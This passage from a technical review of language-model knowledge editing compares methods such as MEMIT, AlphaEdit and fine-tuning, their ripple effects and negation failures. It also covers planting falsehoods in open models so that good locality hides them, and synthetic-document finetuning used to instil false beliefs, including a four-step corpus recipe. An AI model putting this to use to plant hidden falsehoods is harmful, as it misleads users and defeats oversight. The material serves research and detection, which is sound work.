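‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

The same steps as before, without the constraint, lead to the change

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

C₀ stands for K₀K₀ᵀ. The editor estimates it by averaging kkᵀ over sample text and multiplying by a constant, typically 15,000. With a larger constant, the edit preserves old knowledge better but stores new facts less firmly. In the two-neuron example, setting C₀ to the identity halves the update. The output for k is then (0.5, 0.5), midway between the old value and the new one, and the Irish neighbour moves half as far as before.

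MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It makes a sixth of the required change in layer 3, reruns the model to see how much remains, makes a fifth of the remainder in layer 4, and so on through layer 8. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, at 26.6%. Plain fine-tuning on the same facts reached 69.6% on the edited questions, well ahead of ROME.

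### Protecting what is already there

MEMIT trades old knowledge against new. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the tradeoff by allowing only changes that old keys can't detect. They multiply the update by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Whatever the update Δ is, it then follows that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

To construct P, they collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction that none of those keys uses. If the columns of U are these unused directions, then P = UUᵀ, and the full update is

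Δ = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

K_p contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also designed to preserve. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty that keeps the update small.

In the two-neuron example, protecting the Irish neighbour means that the row must give 0 for (0.6, 0.8) while still giving 1 for k. Without the size penalty, the only row that does both is (1, −0.75). This row keeps the neighbour's output exactly where it was, but it is 1.25 times as long as the old row. It also shifts the output for the key (0, 1), which was not on the protected list, by (0.75, −0.75). The simple update had left that output unchanged.

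The row has to be much longer when the keys are very alike. If d is the cosine of the angle between the edited key and a protected one, the row has to be 1/√(1 − d²) times as long. That is 1.25 for d = 0.6, about 2.3 for 0.9 and about 7 for 0.99. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the same relationship for updates of limited size, where the largest change an editor can make to a fact shrinks in proportion to √(1 − d²). If the model gives Britain and Ireland similar keys, an editor needs a much longer row to change the British prime minister without affecting the Irish one.

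The protection is also only approximate. A sample of 100,000 keys uses nearly every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. The method doesn't guarantee protection for facts outside the sample. After 2,000 edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of CounterFact prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, but its score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

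### Learned editors and side memories

MEND trains a second network to edit the weights instead of solving for them. This network takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use for the new fact and converts it into a weight change that should affect less of the rest of the model. The second network must first be trained on examples of edits.

SERAC, GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and put new facts in a side memory. SERAC sends questions about edited facts through a separate set of parameters. GRACE stores pairs of activations and replacement outputs, and substitutes the stored output when a new activation is close enough to a stored one. WISE trains a copy of part of an MLP block and uses a router to choose between the copy and the original. All three can protect unrelated knowledge well, since most questions never reach the side memory. But the old answer is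 still in the main weights, and it returns whenever the system fails to recognise that a question is about an edited fact.

### Testing the answers people would see

By 2025, papers on these methods routinely reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, suspected that the tests were too easy. They assembled 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets and edited each model to correct the answers it had got wrong. When Llama 2 7B had to write its answers as it would for a user, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%.

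One reason for the gap is a testing practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the new answer is "Andy Burnham" and each name is one token. The tester gives the model the question followed by "Andy" and checks whether it predicts "Burnham" next. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that each predicted token is then independent of the model's earlier output. A model that would have started with "Keir" can still get the surname right, and it scores 50% if the test measures the share of matching tokens.

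The tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which affected scores more than teacher forcing did. With ROME edits to Llama 3 8B and no instructions before the question, removing teacher forcing lowered the score only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting the model write until it stopped by itself lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%, as judged by another language model. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or contradicted it. One answered that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". The low scores therefore include many edits that installed the new answer but left the model unable to state it cleanly, so its output was still wrong or useless to a user.

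The following results are for Llama 3 8B on the new questions. In the first two columns, each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, while in the last column the same copy received 1,000 edits one after another.

| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
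| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

GRACE fell furthest because its memory matches activations too narrowly. Putting a general instruction before the question cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2% even with teacher forcing, and to 3.6% without it. However, GRACE did not damage other knowledge, still scoring 100% on unrelated questions after 1,000 edits.

Even a clean, correct answer doesn't show that the model has absorbed the fact. Step 3 of the algorithm only looks for a vector that produces the new name, and nothing in it indicates when that name would be wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an adversarial attack, which also looks for the smallest change that forces a chosen output. The paper found that edited models often gave the new answer even when the question was negated.

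### When edits accumulate

Facts go out of date continually, so a practical method has to work on a model that has already been edited. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli described two kinds of damage in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). At first the model slowly loses earlier edits and other facts, and then a single edit can wreck it. MEMIT lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME did, but it also broke down eventually.

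AlphaEdit lasts longer, though not indefinitely. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed the original results for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. They measured success on CounterFact as before:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
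| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A score near 50% is about what random guessing would produce, because the test compares the probabilities of two answers. GPT-J's return to 97.8% is hard to explain, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the model recovered or the test went wrong.

Other abilities declined too. Llama 3 8B's score on the MMLU benchmark fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at telling dangerous requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. A developer who only wanted to update facts would also have weakened the model's safety training.

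The same study found that AlphaEdit barely worked on two newer models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2, though it did well on Qwen2.5. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the running total, which may undo the calculated change. Phi-3 combines matrices that the method requires to be separate. Edited models also wrote incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits, although their probability scores looked excellent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

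### Why the weights grow

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace much of the collapse to a feedback loop. For the simple update in the two-neuron example, they show that the squared norm of the matrix, the sum of its squared entries, changes with each edit as follows:

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

In the example, the old and new values both have length 1, so the norm stays the same. In a real model, the v* that gradient descent finds in step 3 is usually longer than the value it replaces, so the matrix's norm grows. A matrix with a larger norm produces larger outputs, the next v* has to be larger to outweigh them, and the norm grows again, roughly exponentially. In an example from *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the norm of one matrix in GPT-J rose from 105.51 to 20,946.66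 over 10,000 edits. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called Norm-Anchor Scaling, which takes one line of code. Before writing v* into the weights, it rescales the vector to the length typical of edits to the original model. They tested it on about 20,000 edits, made one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit finished with success rates of 66.3% on CounterFact and 22.3% on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. Rescaling raised these to 98.0% and 93.2%. On Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit finished at 97.3% on ZsRE without rescaling, so the severity of the problem depends on the model.

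These results show that long sequences of edits don't necessarily destroy a model, but not that the edits are precise. Even with the rescaling, Llama 3's score for similar subjects in CounterFact fell from 89.8% to 60.4%, and success still meant only that the model gave one answer a higher probability than another.

Several other methods control the size of updates similarly. UltraEdit keeps running statistics on its input vectors and uses them to normalise each new edit. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) identifies this kind of normalisation as the common ingredient in several durable methods, and removing it caused immediate collapse. With normalisation, early edits can make later ones more stable, because the updates become nearly perpendicular and their size stays bounded.

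*UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over as many as 2 million edits. Its developers did not run a stricter test at that scale, with a language model judging the answers, because of the cost. In the 20,000-edit comparison by Liu and colleagues, UltraEdit with Llama 3 reached 77.6% on ZsRE but only 60.1% on CounterFact, so the reported number of edits is a poor guide to how well a method will do on different facts.

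*HiEdit* (2026) instead chooses different layers to edit for each fact, so that edits are less likely to interfere with each other. In its published examples, the model still gave correct answers from both early and recent edits after 20,000 changes, while models edited with competing methods often lost the early edits or produced broken text.

Side memories avoid the growth problem in the main weights, but they need a way to detect which questions they should apply to. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares several of them after 15,000 edits to Llama 3. GRACE scored 0.99 on the edited questions but 0.28 on rephrased versions, while WISE scored 0.43 and 0.41 respectively. MEMOIR, a newer method of this type, scored 0.87 and 0.78, and 0.98 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. AlphaEdit scored 0.02 in the same comparison.

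### Fine-tuning, done properly

For years, researchers used fine-tuning as a weak baseline in papers on model editing. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that most of them had trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole list repeatedly, so the model learns all the facts together.

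The order of training made a large difference when researchers taught Llama 3 8B 1,000 facts from ZsRE. When they finished training on each fact before starting the next, the model ended up with 75.3% of the facts. It still had 96% of the last 200 but only about half of the first 200, because later training had overwritten the rest. Going through the whole list repeatedly, with the same number of facts per update and the same settings, raised the overall figure to 99.7%, and success on rephrased questions rose from 67.2% to 91.8%. A LoRA-based method improved even more, from 3.8% to 90.5%.

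The model's score on general tasks also improved, from 28.3 to 39.3, but the model was still badly damaged. A method that learned almost none of the facts, and so left the model mostly unchanged, scored about 57. Updating the weights on many facts at a time, instead of one, closed much of the gap.

The researchers then fine-tuned 160 different parts of Llama 3, one at a time, across every layer. Training nearly any of them taught the model the new facts almost perfectly, which fits the earlier finding that editing can often install an answer far from where tracing locates it. The choice of part mattered more for side effects. Training a whole layer helped the model answer rephrased questions, while training a single MLP matrix did less harm to its general ability. For Llama 3 they chose W_out in layer 22, well above the middle layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

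The resulting method, LocFT-BF, handled 100,000 edits and worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters while preserving general ability. It doesn't require an estimate of old keys or a second network. But it revisits the facts during training, so the editor has to keep the full list. To add Burnham's appointment immediately, she would have to train again on every fact she had changed so far. She could instead wait and add a month's changes together, which takes less compute but leaves the model out of date for longer.

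Each fact in these experiments came with only one question and answer. Training on larger batches protected general ability but made the model somewhat worse at answering rephrased questions. Yang and colleagues suggest compensating by adding more wordings of each fact to the training data.

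## What a partial edit leaves inconsistent

An edit that makes a model name Burnham as prime minister changes one answer, but several others should change too. The prime minister's spouse is now Marie-France van Heel instead of Victoria Starmer, Burnham chairs the cabinet, and Starmer is a former prime minister. Many other answers should stay the same. Charles III is still head of state, and Starmer was prime minister in 2025.

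The edit also leaves out related facts. A model whose training data ended in 2025 will have learned that Burnham is mayor of Greater Manchester. Prime ministers sit in Parliament and that mayor can't be an MP, so the model should infer that Burnham has left the post, but the edit doesn't include his successor. It also doesn't include when Burnham became prime minister, or whether Starmer resigned, died or lost an election.

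### Testing the ripples

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, treat a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, each linking an entity to an object through a relation. The ripple effect of an edit is then the set of other facts that the model has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Moving Rome from Italy to France would have a large one, since it changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks facts within two steps of the edited one. Applied to the prime minister, its six tests would look like this:

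| Test | What the edited model should get right |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Starmer is a former prime minister |
| Compositionality I | The spouse of the UK's prime minister is Marie-France van Heel |
| Compositionality II | The head of government of the country where Stonehenge stands is Burnham |
| Subject aliasing | Britain's prime minister is Burnham |
| Preservation | Margaret Thatcher is still on the list of people who have held the office |
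| Relation specificity | The UK's capital is still London |

The edits came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They included 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false statements about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 false statements about popular ones. Each edit had roughly 19 to 27 test questions. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. Even so, average scores across the tests for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits.

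The edited models handled other names for the same subject well, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting. They did much worse on the consequences of an edit. ROME edits to GPT-2 scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of composition. Facts about popular entities, a group that would include the British prime minister, were especially hard to update consistently. On GPT-J, ROME's score for logical generalization was 53.8% for random entities but 5.5% for popular ones, which probably have more connected facts to update.

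When a connected answer was wrong, the edit had usually changed the old answer without correcting it. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the first LLaMA model, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, something like "unknown" in another 45%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in the rest.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On LLaMA, it scored more than 29 points higher than ROME, which edits the weights. GPT-3 still scored only 31–69% on logical generalization with the fact in its prompt, partly because it often declined to answer.

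*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains, with questions that each link two to four facts. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. After editing, models could recall the new facts, but their accuracy on the chained questions fell sharply.

MQuAKE became the standard test for chained questions, but it has serious faults. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that 672 of the 3,000 cases in MQuAKE's most popular subset leave out a link in every version of the question. The questions in one case should be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but are about Mohler's own religion. Some edits also contradict each other. One makes Nintendo the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang, while two others make Fiat the manufacturer. When all 3,000 cases are edited together,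 a third conflict with an edit from another case.

These faults matter most when researchers compare methods after thousands of edits. They affect the original finding less, because cases don't conflict when an editor applies them one at a time, and more than three-quarters of the cases have no missing link.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) offers an explanation for some of these failures. The Stonehenge question doesn't contain the words "United Kingdom", so the model has to work out the country first. By then, the computation has moved past the early and middle layers where the editor made the change. The model looks up the head of government in deeper MLP layers, which still hold the old association. The paper proposes editing those deeper layers as well, using chained questions to determine the change.

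A model that writes out its reasoning might avoid the problem by first writing "Stonehenge is in the United Kingdom" and then answering a direct question about the country. That would help with questions the model breaks down correctly, as long as it doesn't go back to the old fact while reasoning.

### Predicting which facts will move

RippleEdits tests for damage to facts closely related to the edited one, where a person would expect it. It doesn't test, for instance, whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that ripples come mainly from correlations between the model's internal vectors, so an edit can affect facts with no obvious connection to it.

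Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, use those vectors to predict where an edit will cause changes. Their method, CLaRE, runs the unedited model on each fact and saves the vector h at the last token of the subject, in the deepest of the layers that editors usually change. The entanglement of facts i and j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

CLaRE(i, j) = (h_i · h_j) / (‖h_i‖ ‖h_j‖)

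GradSim, an earlier predictor from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), compares the gradients of two facts instead, which requires a backward pass for each fact. CLaRE needs only part of a forward pass and stores one vector per fact. It ran 2.74 times as fast as GradSim and used about a third of the memory.

To test the predictions, Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts on varied subjects and sampled 1,000 pairs for each model, each with one fact to edit and one to watch. They applied five editing methods to three models and measured how much each edit changed the model's output scores for the watched fact and the log-probability of its original answer. They then checked whether the pairs with the highest entanglement also had the largest changes, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the two orders match perfectly.

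For AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, CLaRE had a correlation of 0.876 with the shift in output scores and 0.697 with the change in log-probability, compared with 0.442 and 0.339 for GradSim. CLaRE also had the higher correlations for every other model and method. These correlations may be higher than an editor would see in practice, because the researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which makes any ordering easier to detect.

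CLaRE also predicts only the size of a change. A high score could mean that an edit will correctly update the prime minister's party or that it will wrongly change the capital. An editor can use the scores to choose which of thousands of facts to test, or which to add to the list that a method like AlphaEdit protects, but she still has to know the right answers.

### Moving connected facts together

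Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit disturbed the most, at 71.2%, since the facts closest to an edit may not be in the sample it protects.

Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, plans the new values for a whole group of facts before changing any weights. For each request, it uses logical rules and a language model to draw up a list of connected facts to change and a list of nearby facts to preserve. It then searches for values v_i, one for each fact to change, that minimise

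Σ −log P(o_i* | v_i) + α Σ (1 + d_i) ‖v_i − Wk_i‖² + β Σ s_ij ‖v_i − v_j‖²

The first term favours values that produce their new answers, o_i*. The second penalises large departures from the current output, Wk_i. This penalty grows with d_i, which measures how closely the fact's key resembles a key that should be preserved. The last term keeps the values for two facts close when their keys are close, because a single matrix can't easily turn nearly identical inputs into very different outputs. If the planned values still don't produce the intended answers, the method doesn't make the edit.

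On Llama 3 8B, the method scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity. The best scores among nine other methods were 63.1% and 58.7%. Removing the second term cut relation specificity to 56.1%, and removing the last term cut logical generalization to 61.2%. The method refused 3.7% of the edits, which lowered its success on the requested facts to 96.2%, compared with 99.2% for AlphaEdit. With refusals turned off, it still had the highest scores on both ripple tests, but by smaller margins.

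Every method in this comparison received the connected facts as further edits, so adding them doesn't solve the problem. *ChainEdit* (2025) takes much the same approach, using logical rules to derive the facts that follow from an edit, and it raised AlphaEdit's logical generalization score only from 60.5% to 62.7% in the same comparison. Joint planning does better but still gets more than a quarter of the tested consequences wrong. It also depends on the list of neighbours, and when the researchers inspected a sample of these lists, about one in ten contained an error or a conflict.

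### Negated questions

Danielle Darrieux was a French actress. Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". If the model has learned this as a fact, it should not also answer "English" when the sentence ends with "is not".

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues tried this with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets and two models. They made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100, and counted a response only if it matched the new answer exactly. They also did the reverse, editing the model with "is not English" and then asking the plain question. The table gives the range across the nine methods for Llama 3 8B. High scores are good in the first column and bad in the other two.

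| Dataset | Plain edit, plain question | Plain edit, negated question | Negated edit, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 75.6–86.4% |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 81.9–91.9% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 67.3–81.8% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 34.2–55.8% |

On the first three datasets, the word "not" made surprisingly little difference, whether it appeared in the edit or in the question. On WikiCounterfact, however, the edited models rarely gave the new answer to a negated question, an exception missing from the paper's general conclusion. The same methods can therefore produce edits that handle negation correctly, at least for some kinds of question.

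The researchers then turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. MEMIT edits to Llama 3 succeeded on 98.2% of the plain CounterFact questions, but the model labeled only 64.6% of the matching statements true. On MQuAKE, the figures were 96.7% and 32.8%. For Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT edits succeeded on 93.4% of the plain CounterFact questions, but the model labeled only 37.3% of the statements true. In most of these Qwen tests, the edited model labeled its new fact false more often than true.

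The correct response was always "true", and the researchers dropped statements that a model accepted both before and after editing, so the score mostly measures how often an edit turned "false" into "true". A model that had only become more likely to answer "true" to any statement would also have scored well, which makes the low scores stronger evidence that the edits fell short.

### Do precise edits reward shortcuts?

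Liu and colleagues blame the methods' goal. An editor searches for the smallest change that makes the model output "English" after Darrieux's name. The search doesn't penalise the model for outputting "English" when it shouldn't, so the smallest change may be a direct link from the name to the word that bypasses the rest of the sentence. They conclude that precision and full understanding of a fact inherently conflict in this kind of editing.

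Word order supports part of this argument. Because "is not" comes after "Darrieux", the edited matrix receives the same key in both sentences and returns the same value. Only the later layers can process the sentences differently. If the value makes "English" likely enough, the usual effect of "not" in those layers may be too weak to prevent that answer.

But the experiment has no baseline from before the editing, so it doesn't show how often the original Llama 3 would have completed "is not" with "French". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that unedited models already handle negated statements badly when asked to spot false claims. Some of the failure may therefore be an existing weakness with negation that affects the new fact much as it affected the old one. The 2,000 edits could also have caused general damage that a single edit would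 not.

The true-or-false results are harder to explain as a weakness with negation. An edit can outweigh the old fact without erasing it, and the remaining traces might be enough to make the model answer "false" when it judges a statement.

The argument may not apply to all editing, since Liu and colleagues left out fine-tuning, side memories and learned editors such as MEND. But Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, found a similar failure with a small LoRA adapter. After the edit, their model's probabilities for sentences saying that a fact was "true" or "false" were less consistent than before. Their method trains only on examples of the desired answer but doesn't search for a vector at the subject's name, which suggests that the problem is the one-sided objective more than the choice of where to edit.

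Joint Neighborhood Optimization provides some evidence that a better objective helps. Its objective includes facts that should stay the same, and removing the term that protects them mainly hurt performance on those facts. However, those facts answer different questions about nearby entities, and Huang and colleagues didn't test negation. *The Impact of Negated Text* used AlphaEdit to install negated facts directly. Performance on negated text improved slightly, but performance on ordinary statements got worse on one of the detection tests.

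The evidence shows that editors shouldn't expect a model to follow distinctions that were absent from the objective, but not that precise editing must produce shortcuts. A direct test would penalize "English" after "is not" during the search for the new value, then try forms that the search had not included, such as "It is false that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is". If the model also improved on those forms, the original objective caused the problem. If it improved only on the included forms, the editor would have replaced one shortcut with several.

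### What counts as consistent

All these tests assume that someone knows which answers should change. Philosophers have studied this as the problem of belief revision: how a rational person should adjust her beliefs when she learns something that contradicts them. The classic theory is called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything the sentences imply. To revise K with a new sentence p, she first gives up enough beliefs that K no longer implies "not p", and then adds p and its consequences:

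K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

When an edit contradicts what a model already encodes, the difficulty is choosing which claim to give up. Suppose a model encodes that Starmer is prime minister and that the United Kingdom has only one prime minister at a time. If an editor adds that Burnham is prime minister, any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Removing the claim about Starmer would resolve the contradiction, but so would keeping it and allowing the country to have two prime ministers.

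Under AGM, the beliefs to give up are those with the least explanatory power and informational value, but philosophers have never agreed on how to measure these. W. V. Quine described beliefs as a web, in which those near the centre are harder to overturn than those at the edge, though any belief can be overturned. The rule that there is one prime minister is nearer the centre than the name of the current one. People know this without thinking about it, but a single edited sentence doesn't include this information.

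There is often no clearly right way to update the facts related to an edited one. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. There are many possibilities and little reason to prefer one. An edit that made Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots could make both American, both Canadian or both something else. Researchers might also test a method's limits with more extreme edits, such as changing the moon's composition to cheese, and nobody could list all the consequences of those.

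One reply is that practical updates are easier than these examples. Burnham did take office, so there is a public record of when and why he did, and of what happened to Starmer. An editor can look up and state the spouse, the party and the new mayor. Much of the indeterminacy comes from the false statements that researchers use as test edits, which describe worlds that never existed. Benchmarks can also limit scoring to consequences that have one right answer, as RippleEdits and MQuAKE try to do.

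Hase and colleagues suggest another reply, which is to replace all-or-nothing belief with probability. They built an artificial world from Wikidata in which, for example, where people studied affects which jobs they are likely to have. An ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule would then calculate

P(job | person) = Σ P(job | school) · P(school | person)

with the sum running over all possible schools. Suppose 60% of one architecture school's graduates become architects, compared with 2% of everyone else. If an edit raises the probability that a person went there from 5% to 95%, the probability that she is an architect should rise from about 5% to about 57%. The edit doesn't make her an architect, but it should make the model expect that she is one.

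They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world and edited it with a rank-one LoRA adapter. The model gave the new answer to every edited question. When the ideal reasoner's best answer to a connected question changed, the model gave that answer only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. As in the usual tests, the edits were successful and local, but the model rarely made the other changes that should have followed from them.

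The model was very small, and its probabilities for negated and combined sentences were already inconsistent before the edit, so a larger one might do better. The researchers also decided which facts depend on which, so the ideal reasoner partly reflects their choices. Their approach defines "consistent" exactly in an artificial world, but somebody would still have to specify those dependencies for the real one.

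Hase and colleagues also doubt whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. The model learned from many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts. When it continues a news story from 2025, it should still write "Prime Minister Keir Starmer", even after an edit that names a new prime minister. An edit made from a single sentence, with no date or source, doesn't show which contexts it applies to. Training on fuller documents can supply that information, though the model may still learn the fact only superficially.

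### Harm in use

Inconsistency does the most harm when people act on a model's answers. Suppose a hospital edits its assistant because the recommended dose of a drug has halved. A doctor asks for the dose and gets the new figure. Later she asks for an infusion rate for a patient, and the model calculates it from the old dose without showing which dose it used. She has less reason to check the rate than if nobody had edited the model, because she has already seen it give the right dose.

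A partial edit can also leave a model inconsistent when its reasoning is visible. *CRANE* (2026) studied edits to models that reason about images and text, and found that they reason about contradictions between an edited fact and the rest of their knowledge, which ordinary models tend to accept. Such a model may then reject the edit. Fine-tuning and LoRA changed the weights deeply enough for new facts to generalise, but they also destroyed the format of the model's reasoning. GRACE and a prompt-based method preserved the format, but their edits didn't generalise.

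Narrow tests can also mislead a developer into thinking an edited model is ready to release. On MQuAKE, Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 91.4% of the plain questions but classified only 33.5% of the corresponding statements as true. A company that reported the first figure to customers or a regulator would describe the test accurately but give a badly wrong impression of what the model could do with the facts.

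Someone could also use these methods to plant a falsehood in an open model and then distribute the model. Good locality would help hide the falsehood, since the model would perform normally on almost everything else. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work showing that inserting falsehoods into a model is easier than correcting its mistakes. At present, poor ripple effects offer some protection, because a planted claim often conflicts with the model's other answers. Methods that spread an edit more consistently would make honest updates more reliable but also make planted falsehoods harder to notice.

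### Checks that would expose these problems

A model may state the new fact but act on the old one. The most useful check for this is a task that requires the new fact without asking for it. The hospital could have the model calculate doses for sample patients and compare the results with correct calculations. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) also helps to find the cause by scoring the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question separately. It distinguishes chains that begin with the edited fact from those that end with it. If the model gets both steps right but the whole question wrong, it has the new fact but isn't using it.

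A developer should ask the original model the same questions as the edited one, including negated versions and an equal mix of true and false statements. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the edit caused a weakness or the model already had it. She also needs to test facts that she didn't edit. Zhong and colleagues found that methods with an outside memory often retrieved an irrelevant edit when a question called for unedited knowledge. Researchers who test only the edited cases won't see this failure. CLaRE could help her choose which unedited facts to test first, and she should add a random sample in case its predictions miss something.

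A planted falsehood is easiest to detect when the original developer has published a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Without a trusted original, a tester can ask about the same fact directly, in reverse, as a true-or-false statement, and through its consequences, then investigate any answers that disagree. A careful editor could still make all of these answers consistent with the falsehood, so the tester would have to check important claims against a source outside the model.

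## Training a new fact in with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) supplies the background that a one-sentence edit leaves out. An editor has a language model write thousands of documents as if the new fact were established, then trains the target model on them much as in pretraining. The editor doesn't choose a layer or calculate a matrix, so training can store the fact in any of the weights it changes.

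Researchers at Anthropic described the method in April 2025. Safety researchers use it largely to give models false beliefs, for example that they are in real use when they are being tested, and to study how they then behave. Most of the evidence on the method therefore concerns false facts.

### From a claim to a corpus

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a procedure with four steps:

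1. **Describe a world.** The editor writes several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. For Burnham, these would cover Starmer's resignation, the handover on 20 July and the new mayor.
2. **Generate documents.** A language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then lists ideas for each kind, writes the documents in full, and finally criticises and revises them.
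3. **Add ordinary text.** The editor mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages and puts a short tag at the start of each synthetic document.
4. **Fine-tune.** She trains the model to predict the next token throughout the mixture, usually with a LoRA adapter.

For each fact, they used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens, which cost about $80 to generate with a small Claude model.

The description in step 1 can also specify less obvious consequences, such as whether the Earth's year is still the same length if gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

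Step 3 protects locality. A model trained on thousands of documents about one subject tends to bring that subject up everywhere. One model, trained on false trial results for the ALS drug Relyvrio, could mention the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. The web pages reduce this tendency, and the tag reduces it further. The model sees the tag but doesn't have to predict it, so the loss for a document with tokens x₁, x₂, … is

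L = −Σ log P(x_t | tag, x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The model learns that documents beginning with the tag are about Relyvrio, so it has less reason to predict mentions of the drug in other text. It can still state the fact it learned in conversations without the tag.

### What the documents need

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of the documents matter. They started with poor documents, which contained contradictions, vague references to the claim and unfilled placeholders for names, and had Claude improve one quality at a time. Belief in the claim rose substantially when Claude made the documents match the description or state the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

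The apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference when the researchers rewrote the finished documents to attribute the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular. They also put a notice at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in only the least plausible claims, even though the model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked about them.

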